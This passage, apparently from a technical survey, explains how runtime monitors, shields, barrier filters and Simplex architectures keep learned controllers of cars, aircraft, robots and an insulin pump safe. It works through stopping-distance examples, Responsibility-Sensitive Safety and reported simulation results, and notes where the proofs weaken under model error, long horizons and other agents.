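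Suppose an engineer makes a fine-grained model of the car with steps of 0.1 seconds. The state with a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 32 metres remains after the first 26 rounds of elimination. The 27th round removes it, because even under full braking the car crosses the line during the 27th step, still moving at about 4 m/s. Each round extends the horizon by one step, but in use the shield only has to look up the next state.

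*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states that a classical shield of this kind is both sound and transparent, provided the model is right. Most of the effort goes into building and searching the model. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the model into parts and processes them in parallel so that shielding scales better to larger problems.

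### Shields that permit some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that carries even a tiny unavoidable risk. If a robot's floor is slippery everywhere, it may block nearly everything. Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk instead. Let *V*min(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from *s*, and let *Q*min(*s*, *u*) be the lowest achievable probability after taking action *u*. In the version that Heck and colleagues describe, the shield permits *u* if

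δ · *Q*min(*s*, *u*) ≤ *V*min(*s*),

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions. At δ = 0.5 it also permits actions that double the minimum risk.

This check limits the risk of each action but not of the whole run. If a controller takes 100 permitted actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 still allowed a few violations in small simulated worlds.

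Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can limit the overall probability of failure without interfering with some acceptable controllers. Suppose the rule allows at most a 50% chance of failure, and the system moves left or right with equal probability. On each side, one action is safe and the other always leads to failure. A controller that takes the risky action only on the left, or only on the right, fails half the time, which the rule allows. A controller that takes it on both sides always fails.

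When the system has gone left and the controller proposes the risky action, the shield cannot determine what the controller would have done on the right. If it permits the action on both sides, it permits the controller that always fails. If it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a controller that obeys the rule. As with hyperproperties, the rule depends on all possible runs, and a monitor observes only one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that decide in advance where to allow the risk, for example only on the left. These shields are sound for the model, but they must reject some acceptable controllers.

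### Computing the set in advance or simulating the backup

All these monitors must check whether a state is in *S*. Engineers can compute *S* in advance, as with the formula for the car, the grid of values or the winning region. The check is then quick during operation, but finding a large enough set may be impossible for a complicated machine.

The alternative is to simulate the backup during operation. The monitor starts from the state that the proposed action would produce and predicts what would happen if the backup took over there. It permits the action if the predicted path obeys the rule at every step and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. For a car, these are the states in which it is stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a clear area. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe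 orbit.

The same induction applies. If the simulation from the current state succeeds and the backup takes over, the machine moves to the second state on the predicted path. The rest of that path still obeys the rule, and one more step at the end stays inside the small safe set, so the simulation from the new state succeeds too. The states that pass the test therefore form a forward invariant set, although nobody has written it down. For the car at 20.3 m/s, the simulation has to cover 3.4 seconds of braking.

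Simulation adapts more easily to change. If an obstacle moves, the monitor can use the new position in its next simulation, whereas a set computed in advance may need recomputing. But the prediction must be accurate over the whole manoeuvre, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. A simulation that checks only separate moments could also miss a brief violation between them. Engineers can balance the two approaches, since a larger set computed in advance shortens the simulation needed to reach it.

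The backup can be an unverified program, such as a neural network that searches for an escape path, if the monitor checks each path before relying on it. If the network later fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed. Sha's sorting example relies on the same kind of check.

Simulation also works with barrier functions. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) defines *h* as the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin with which the path ends inside the small safe set. The filter then makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier inequality. It uses the backup only for prediction and never needs to hand control to it. This calculation is fast for smooth systems in which the control enters linearly. It becomes a much slower search over discrete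 choices when the system switches between different equations of motion, so He and colleagues also developed an approximation that stays safe.

Some approximations fail to keep the machine out of forbidden states. Wang and colleagues smoothed a barrier function of this type to speed up their filter. The original function had a false-safe rate of 2.4%, but with the smoothed version the car finished only 73 of 100 trials without a collision. They suspect that the smoothing introduced the errors.

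### Learned safety functions

For machines with too many state variables for a grid, researchers increasingly train neural networks to approximate *h* or *V*. In Wang and colleagues' race-track trials, the networks often worked better than the formulas. One learned barrier function never labelled an unsafe state as safe, and the car finished every trial without a collision. Its false-unsafe rate, a measure of how often it labelled safe states as unsafe, was 37%.

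But the network is a learned component, and good results in trials don't prove that it is sound. Wang and colleagues used a statistical test to limit its errors in a more detailed racing model. They sampled a million starting states that the network had certified and simulated each for two seconds. They set the test so that, with near certainty, at most 1% of the certified states could lead to a violation in that time. This guarantee is far weaker than an induction over an unlimited horizon, and it applies only if starting states in service follow the same distribution as the sample. Methods that cover the worst case need a known model or extra mathematical conditions, and those that track sets of states through a network need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods for verifying these functions are much less developed than methods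 for building them.

A system can also extend its safe set as it learns. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that works with any learning method and collects data to propose a larger set. The shield replaces the old set only if the new one passes a separate certification test.

### Margins for disturbance and sensor error

The proofs so far assume an exact model and exact measurements. Engineers relax this by adding a disturbance *w* to the model and assuming that it stays within known bounds. The induction still works if *S* is forward invariant under the backup for every *w* within the bounds and the monitor permits an action only if every possible next state is in *S*.

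Each method handles disturbances differently. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and shields treat the disturbance as an opponent that always makes the worst move for the machine. A barrier filter must satisfy its inequality for every possible disturbance *w*. Hobbs and colleagues show that checking the corners is enough when *w* enters linearly and its bounds form a box. A monitor that simulates the backup must predict the whole range of states the machine might reach instead of a single path.

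The bounds may come from physics, tests or data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that learn a machine's equations of motion and estimate the remaining error. Some give fixed bounds, while others give bounds that hold with a stated probability, which makes the safety guarantee probabilistic too. The estimates also depend on assumptions. One method, for instance, becomes overconfident if the engineer has chosen the wrong type of equation.

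We can calculate these margins for the car. If the brakes might deliver only 5 m/s², the monitor must use 5 instead of 6 in the formula. If the speedometer may read up to 0.5 m/s too low, the monitor adds 0.5 m/s to the reading. If the distance sensor may read up to a metre too high, the monitor subtracts a metre. A delay before the brakes respond has the same effect as a longer interval between checks.

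| What the monitor allows for, at a measured 20 m/s | Gap needed to leave the learned controller in control |
|---|---|
| Exact model and readings, check every 0.1 s | 36.4 m |
| Brakes that take 0.2 s to respond | 42.5 m |
| Brakes as weak as 5 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| Brakes as weak as 5 m/s², and both sensor errors | 46.3 m |
| Exact model and readings, check every second | 65.6 m |

On most days the brakes deliver their full 6 m/s², so a monitor that allows for weak brakes and both sensor errors takes control about 10 metres earlier than necessary.

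When the bounds don't hold, the induction fails at the step where the backup is supposed to keep the car in *S*. Suppose the monitor is designed for braking of at least 5 m/s², but the road is so slippery that the brakes deliver only 4.7. If the learned controller has been holding a steady 20 m/s and the monitor intervenes with 43 metres left, the car stops just in time. If the controller accelerates in the last 0.1 seconds before the monitor intervenes, the car may hit the wall. Safety then depends again on the behaviour of the learned controller, which the proof was meant to make irrelevant. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall even from a steady 20 m/s, and in the worst case it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

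Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup that steers the machine back into *S* after an unexpected push, and a buffer zone from which it can always do so. This extends the guarantee to somewhat larger disturbances, but not to those that push the machine beyond the buffer. For a collision that has become unavoidable, they point to methods that choose the manoeuvre expected to do the least damage.

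## Why the proofs weaken over longer horizons and among other agents

The monitor for the car approaching a wall never predicts more than about three and a half seconds ahead, yet its guarantee has no time limit, because a stopped car can stay stopped. "Horizon" can mean how long a guarantee lasts, which depends on whether the system can always reach a permanently safe fallback, or how far ahead the monitor must predict, which depends on how long it takes to reach that fallback.

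A fixed-wing aircraft has no such fallback, and circling in a clear area is only a partial substitute. At 100 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 3.5 kilometres across and takes nearly two minutes to fly. The aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, and while it circles, the engineers need some assurance that no other aircraft will enter the circle. They must either predict the traffic for many minutes or accept a guarantee that holds only for a limited time.

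Even a car has a permanently safe fallback only if it is alone on the road. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway keeps it from hitting anything ahead, but a lorry may hit it from behind. Without a permanent fallback, the guarantee is only as reliable as the prediction, and predictions become less accurate over longer horizons and when other agents are present.

### Errors that grow with prediction time

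If the model of a car's brakes is wrong by 0.5 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 25 centimetres after one second, 2.8 metres after 3.3 seconds and 25 metres after ten. Engineers can cover such an error with a margin if the manoeuvre is short.

Small errors can grow quickly in unstable systems. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple system in which one variable changes at a rate that includes *a* times its own value. If *a* is −1 per second, an error in that variable shrinks to 5% of its original size in three seconds. If *a* is +1, the error grows in proportion to *e*ᵗ, so an error of 1 millimetre becomes 2 centimetres after three seconds and 22 metres after ten.

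Better sensors help little when errors grow exponentially. In this system, making the first measurement ten times as accurate extends a useful prediction by only 2.3 seconds. Extending it from ten seconds to twenty would take a measurement 22,000 times as accurate. Frequent checks don't remove the problem either, because the monitor must still predict the whole backup manoeuvre from each fresh reading. A backup that keeps correcting itself during the manoeuvre does help, because its corrections can stop the error from growing.

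### The cost of more variables

Computing the safe set in advance avoids long predictions during operation, but a realistic vehicle model soon exceeds the practical limit of about six state variables. A reachability grid with 100 points per dimension has 10⁶ cells in three dimensions, enough for a car's position and heading at a fixed speed. The racing car in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) has eight state variables, including sideslip and torque, so the same grid would have 10¹⁶ cells. A computer that updates a billion cells per second would take a millisecond for one pass over the three-dimensional grid and almost four months for one pass over the eight-dimensional grid, and the method needs many passes.

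Each additional agent adds variables to the problem. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues considered three cars that must avoid one another in *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025). This problem has nine variables and would need a grid of 10¹⁸ cells, so they trained a neural network to approximate the solution. In simulated trials with a safety filter, an earlier kind of learned barrier function wrongly predicted safety 28% to 31% of the time, compared with 0.8% to 2.2% for the new network. They then used three million simulated starts to choose an extra margin. With that margin, they saw no false predictions of safety, but the network wrongly rejected safe starts in 7% to 16% of trials. The resulting assurance is statistical and covers a limited time.

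### Small miss rates over many steps

An invariant holds no matter how many steps the system takes, but small error rates accumulate, as with the shields that permit some risk. Suppose a controller proposes a violation at each of 100 steps, and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Bringing that figure down to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.01% per step. A step may be a software call by an LLM agent or a check by a car's monitor. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour. Engineers who don't know whether the errors are independent can only add up the rates, and 100 steps at 1% each give an upper bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing.

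Very low accident rates are also hard to confirm. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted automated cars to have at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They estimated that checking this by test driving would take about thirty billion miles, and that any change to the software would require repeating the test. They proposed to prove that the car's driving decisions were safe and to reserve statistical testing for its sensors.

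### Assuming the best or the worst of other people

A proof about driving decisions has to assume something about how everyone else on the road will behave. One option is to assume that they will carry on as they are. Many automatic emergency brakes work roughly this way, acting when the cars would collide within about two seconds at their present speeds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) points out that such a brake would let a car driving at 10 m/s follow three centimetres behind another driving at 9.99 m/s.

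The opposite approach is to allow for anything people could physically do. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s in any direction can cover 6.7 metres, so almost everyone on the pavement could be in front of the car before it stopped.

Slowing down doesn't solve this. If a pedestrian is standing one metre from the car's path and could step into it within half a second, the car must always be able either to stop short of that point or to get past it in half a second. No speed allows this for a car four metres long, because once it is too close to stop, it can't get clear in time. The car therefore has to wait until the pedestrian leaves, and on a busy street it may never move.

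A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that absolute safety is impossible, and that a car forbidden from entering such situations would have to stay in the parking lot.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a way to plan for the worst that other people might reasonably do. Under its five rules, drivers must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way, and they must take care where they can't see and avoid any accident that they can avoid without causing another.

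For the first rule, RSS sets a minimum following distance:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*,

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the car in front. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking that its designers expect of the car in front. The first three terms are the gap the car needed in front of a wall, with the response time in place of the interval between checks. The last term subtracts the distance that the car in front covers before it stops.

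Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and another 38.5 while braking. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of 23.9 metres.

If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision can happen in the meantime, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. The proof therefore covers the whole journey by induction and doesn't require predicting the traffic minutes ahead.

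RSS also avoids the dimension problem by having the car calculate an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately, then obey the strictest. This works only because RSS includes only duties that never conflict. If a driver also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

The price is an assumption about *B*. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs five more metres than it has and hits the other at nearly 8 m/s. Designers can choose a larger *B*, but the gap grows:

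| Hardest braking expected of the car in front | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| 10 m/s² | 28.9 m |
| It could stop instantly | 48.9 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say openly that this is a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the numbers.

### Numbers that nobody knows exactly

Regulators would have trouble doing so. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than one g (about 10 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably can. Some owners fit better brakes and tyres. The rear car's braking is uncertain too, since brakes can overheat or get wet, and a tight bend uses up some of the tyres' grip.

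On an icy hill, the fallback may not exist. If the coefficient of friction is 0.1, a car going down a slope steeper than about 10% cannot stop, however hard it brakes. No following distance is then safe if the car in front can stop. Using icy-hill distances everywhere would cover more cases, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use such a car. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories and proving a safe distance for each where one exists. The car could still pick the wrong category, or the road could change while it is braking.

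Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula for safe following distance, which compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² is behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But the car gains 12.5 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry while both are still braking. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover to show that the rule for following distance prevents collisions in a formal model of the cars. Such a proof can rule out mistakes in the reasoning, but the braking figures are still assumptions.

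### Safety and blame

Under RSS, the guarantee weakens from not crashing to not being to blame for a crash, as RSS defines blame. Intel, which owned Mobileye, announced the model in 2017 as a way to settle "liability and blame". EE Times reported that observers were asking whether safety and assigning fault were the same thing. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at Duke University, told the magazine that what computer scientists call provably safe is not what test engineers would call safe.

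In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may approach at normal speed because, if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, it is not responsible for hitting them and the guarantee still holds.

Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that human judgment includes avoiding accidents "and not merely avoiding blame". A car with a green light must still brake for a vehicle that is blocking the junction, and it may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. It must not cause a second accident to avoid the first, even one that looks milder, because severity is easy to misjudge. Shashua added that Mobileye had compared RSS with 37 types of crash, covering 99.4% of the six million crashes in a US government study, and had found none where the RSS result went against common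 sense.

The reply describes the rules fairly, but it doesn't restore the stronger guarantee. The duty to avoid other people's accidents applies only where an escape exists, and the car plans its escape by assuming that the other road user will carry on as before. The duty should prevent some crashes, but nobody can prove in advance which ones. The comparison with crash types tests whether RSS blames the right driver, not how often cars would crash. The blame may also be wrong in some cases. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can hold a driver responsible for departing from the proper response when doing so helped others.

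Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the stronger result that no collisions can occur if every road user follows the rules. That condition is plainly false on roads shared with human drivers. *Vision Zero* adds that hardware faults and perception errors could still cause accidents even if everyone followed the rules.

Other methods involve a similar trade-off. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes planners that calculate everywhere other road users could go, but leave out behaviour that would make those users solely responsible for a crash. According to the paper, such methods can guarantee that a car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

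### Road users that the sensors cannot see

A monitor can't respond to someone it hasn't detected, so it also needs assumptions about hidden people. Suppose a child might run out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time if it is travelling at 30 km/h or less. The limit falls to about 10 km/h if the child might appear two metres ahead, and no speed is safe if the child might appear right in front of the bumper.

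RSS deals with hidden road users by assuming a reasonable maximum speed for them. At a junction where a building blocks the view, a car that had to allow for hidden traffic at any speed could never pull out. If it can assume a maximum speed, it can edge forward slowly enough to stop for anything moving no faster than that.

The vehicle in front can also hide a hazard. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS allows this by assuming that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. But that driver may approach a stopped car without braking and swerve around it at the last moment. The car behind may then hit the stopped car even though it has followed every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is clearly responsible for such an accident, because the driver who swerved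 was not part of the collision.

### Filters that keep their rule and cause other trouble

A filter can also work exactly as proved and still make the system fail. Choi and colleagues show this with the three-variable system described earlier, in which *x*₁ must never be negative and *x*₃ changes at the rate 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃. In simulation, the controller alone kept *x*₁ from going negative and brought the system to its target. When the researchers added a barrier filter, it intervened because *x*₁ was falling too quickly towards zero. The filter also kept *x*₁ from going negative, but *x*₃ grew without limit.

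In the equation, once *x*₃ is positive, it can shrink only if 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative enough to outweigh it. The barrier condition keeps 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ at zero or above, so *x*₃ must grow at least as fast as *e*ᵗ. The filter is sound for its rule, which doesn't involve *x*₃.

Something similar happened with a simulated pole on a cart. The filter had to keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. It did so by pushing the cart, which drifted steadily away. On a real track, the cart would eventually reach the end.

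Choi and colleagues note that earlier studies had found another side effect, deadlock. If an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, a filter that makes the smallest possible change may slow the robot to a halt, because the rule doesn't require it to steer around the obstacle. Two cars at a narrow gap may each wait indefinitely for the other without breaking a rule against collisions. Getting through eventually is a liveness property, which the designers have to provide for separately.

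For the drifting cart, Choi and colleagues added a motor that could turn the pole and a second condition that kept the cart's position and speed under control. The filter then satisfied both conditions, and the pole reached its target angle. They could not make a similar repair in the three-variable system with one control, and they advise against using the filter there. Their analysis assumes unlimited control force, but a real motor may be too weak to keep the rule and stop the drift at the same time.

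## Machine-checked designs, simulations and flight tests

A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, can rule out mistakes like the one Koopman and colleagues found in the formula for following distance. But only measurements can show whether a real machine behaves like the model in the proof.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts with a proof, checked by a theorem prover, that a model of a controller and its physical surroundings is safe. It then derives formulas that compare the model with sensor readings during operation.

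Their main example is a water tank whose level *x* must never exceed *m*. The controller sets the net inflow *f*, between −1 and 1 units per second, at least once every ε seconds. In the model, it can choose any inflow in this range up to (*m* − *x*)/ε, the rate that would fill the tank in ε seconds. If the level changes at exactly the rate *f*, the tank never overflows.

ModelPlex derives three monitors from such a model. The controller monitor checks that each command is within the permitted range before it takes effect. The model monitor checks that each new level reading equals the previous one plus *f* times the elapsed time. A leak or a stuck valve breaks that equation even if every command was correct. The prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

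The derivation is a proof. It starts from the question of whether any run of the model could lead from the previous reading to the present one. Answering this directly would mean solving differential equations during operation, so the theorem prover reduces it to arithmetic beforehand. The resulting controller monitors are short. The one for the tank has 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, the one for a cruise control has 78, and the one for a ground robot has 108.

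The model monitor may detect a departure from the model too late. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a reading every two seconds. When the controller commanded too much inflow, the controller monitor rejected the command before it took effect. Later, an extra inflow of 0.05 units per second began. The model monitor could detect this only at the next reading, when the level was already 0.1 higher than predicted. The tank still had room, so the fallback kept it from overflowing. If the controller had set the largest permitted inflow just before the disturbance, the level would have reached 1.1 before the alarm.

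The prediction monitor prevents this by lowering the permitted inflow by 0.05 to leave room for the disturbance. An engineer has to supply that figure. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit. Engineers must also include ordinary sensor noise in the model, because a monitor built on an exact model would trigger the fallback too often.

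### Proofs about aircraft

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, and ACAS X is a complete redesign of it led by the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover to identify the geometric configurations of the aircraft in which the advice is safe. Engineers can compare those configurations with the advice the system actually gives. While ACAS X was still in development, the study found cases where the two did not match.

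The result depends on what the other aircraft may do. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, note that earlier analyses of ACAS X and its predecessor severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres, so those analyses give only limited guarantees in real encounters. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same difficulty on the road.

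Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used a theorem prover to check the general induction argument for Simplex designs (*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, 2024). Engineers then only have to prove that each new machine meets the argument's conditions. The learned controller can remain a black box, apart from limits such as a maximum speed.

They applied this result to three drone operations. In one, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller flies it in an inner circle. When the aircraft enters the surrounding ring, the backup turns it around and flies it to the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the turn. At 20 m/s, with a check every half second and a turning radius of 40 metres, that is 10 + 80 = 90 metres.

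In another example, one drone follows a second. While working on the proof, the researchers found that they could complete it only by limiting the time between checks to the time the follower needs to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum. But a theorem prover can't detect what the model omits. The airspace example leaves out wind, which could carry a real aircraft out of the ring while it turns.

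### Retraining a controller behind a monitor

In the original Simplex architecture, the backup stays in control after a fault until a person restores the main controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the learned controller while the backup is in control, then switches back to it. During retraining, the software simulates what the learned controller would have done and penalises any action from which the backup could not have recovered.

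Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup brakes, picks a clear direction at random and drives slowly to safety. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. In those 456 runs, the backup was in control for a total of 70,974 steps of a tenth of a second, or about 16 seconds per run, which is how much time the design spends at reduced performance. They rely on the proof to rule out collisions.

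They then tested the learned controller without the monitor, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining:

| Result of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an action that would have triggered the monitor | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

About 71,000 updates during retraining improved the controller more than three million further samples of ordinary training did. The monitor had picked out the situations that the controller handled badly. But even after retraining, eight runs in a thousand would still have needed the monitor.

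Their second system was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the backup can only turn the pump off. They deliberately used a badly trained controller. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the monitor, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained controller did so in none.

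The safe range for blood glucose is 4 to 11 mmol/L, but the monitor enforces only the lower limit because turning off the pump cannot bring high glucose down. The patient was simulated with a set of linear equations, and the monitor used the same equations to predict the effect of each dose. A real patient whose body responds differently could still receive too much insulin.

### Whether controllers come to depend on the monitor

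A controller trained with a monitor may never learn to avoid the actions the monitor blocks. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, using two standard learning algorithms and training each controller for a million steps. In one version, the monitor replaced every unrecoverable action with the backup controller's action, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the action the controller had proposed, which was penalized heavily, and the backup ended the run safely.

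They then ran each controller from 1,000 random starting points and stopped a run as soon as the controller proposed an unrecoverable action. The controllers trained on replacements proposed one in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties never did in 500 steps. This is probably because the replacements removed every bad proposal and its consequences from the training data.

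The result was the same when the monitor chose its replacements at random from the recoverable actions. Some earlier methods allow this, including the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Those shields require a finite list of states and actions, so the pendulum test imitates only how they replace actions.

A controller's dependence on its monitor doesn't make the system unsafe while a sound monitor is running. But the backup will often be in control, and if the monitor fails, the system will be left with a controller that isn't safe on its own. In one test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor overrode a pendulum controller on 80.6% of steps.

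A monitor can also improve what a controller learns. The controllers in *Learning When to Act* choose both an action and how long to wait before the next update, and longer waits reduce communication. When the researchers removed the monitor's override and penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor drone. The last two systems also strayed further from their targets. The researchers removed the override and penalty together, so the comparison can't show which one helped.

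Results of this kind can vary a lot with the random numbers used in training. *Learning When to Act* compares the best version saved from each training run, and Phan and colleagues ran one training experiment for each combination of algorithm and method. Hamilton and colleagues were more rigorous in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), training 880 controllers and averaging each combination over ten random seeds. The pendulum result is so lopsided that chance is unlikely to explain it, but it comes from one simple machine.

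### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

Engineers may be unable to verify even the backup controller of a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the monitor simulate each of the backup's plans during operation and fall back on the last one that passed. The paper proves that the system stays safe even if both the main and backup controllers are faulty, provided the first stored plan is safe and the monitor's model is right.

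In one simulation, 12 robots on a circle had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of one another. The monitor rejected ten proposals, every robot reached its target, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units. For seven robots, the monitor needed about two milliseconds to allow for bounded disturbances as well.

Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks that compress the advice tables of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, though the accepted minimum is 500 feet. When the monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the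 monitored aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The monitor also reduced needless manoeuvring. Four aircraft relying on the networks alone stayed 5,342 feet apart but took long detours. With the monitor, they flew much straighter and came within 1,600 feet of each other.

A margin of half a foot among 15 fast jets is possible only because the monitor's model and the simulated aircraft were the same program. The test shows that the monitor's software carries out the proof correctly for 240 variables, but it couldn't have revealed an error in the aircraft model. A gust that moved one jet by a foot could have put it in breach of the 1,500-foot rule, though not the 500-foot minimum. The design also assumes that one system controls every aircraft in the group.

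Computing time is also a constraint. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so predicting one minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on a single processor, but the system decides every two seconds. Dividing the work among 15 processors would cut this to about one second. If a check finishes late, the aircraft stay on their stored plan, where they are safe but make no progress towards their destinations.

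### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

All these simulations give the monitor the machine's position, but a taxiing system built by the aerospace company Collins has to estimate it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that finds the centreline of a runway in camera images and steers by it. The rule that the aircraft must stay on the pavement is purely physical, but the monitor can enforce it only with a reliable estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

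Collins used three conventional estimates, based on satellite positioning, edge detection in camera images and accelerometers. The system selects the one with the smallest expected error. It then predicts where the aircraft would stop and, if that point is too far from the centreline, orders the aircraft to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft blocks the runway less often. Engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects an estimate and issues these orders, with a proof that the software is correct.

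To provoke errors, Collins trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both demonstrations the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs without a violation rate, so they show that the design can catch a badly trained network but not how reliably it does so. The proof covers the choice among the estimates but not the accuracy of the chosen one. Cofer also questions more generally whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

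### Giving the learned controller more room

Recent work tries to make sound monitors intervene less. The method of Maderbacher and colleagues enlarges the recoverable region during operation by proving new states safe. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025) reports results from simulated Formula 1 tracks, where a racing car started with no recoverable region and ran for 15,000 control cycles, or about seven and a half laps. The backup took over 123 times when the software tried to add small regions. It took over 268 times when the software tried to add regions four times as wide, because proofs for wide regions failed more often. The small regions required 2,945 successful proofs and the wide ones 803.

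Each proof took less than a second on a desktop computer. If the backup cannot recover from a state, the software can search for a short sequence of commands that does recover, prove that the sequence works, and add it to the backup. All this depends on a very simple model in which the car can change speed instantly. The backup steers to the middle of the road and stops, which a real racing car would need a considerable distance to do.

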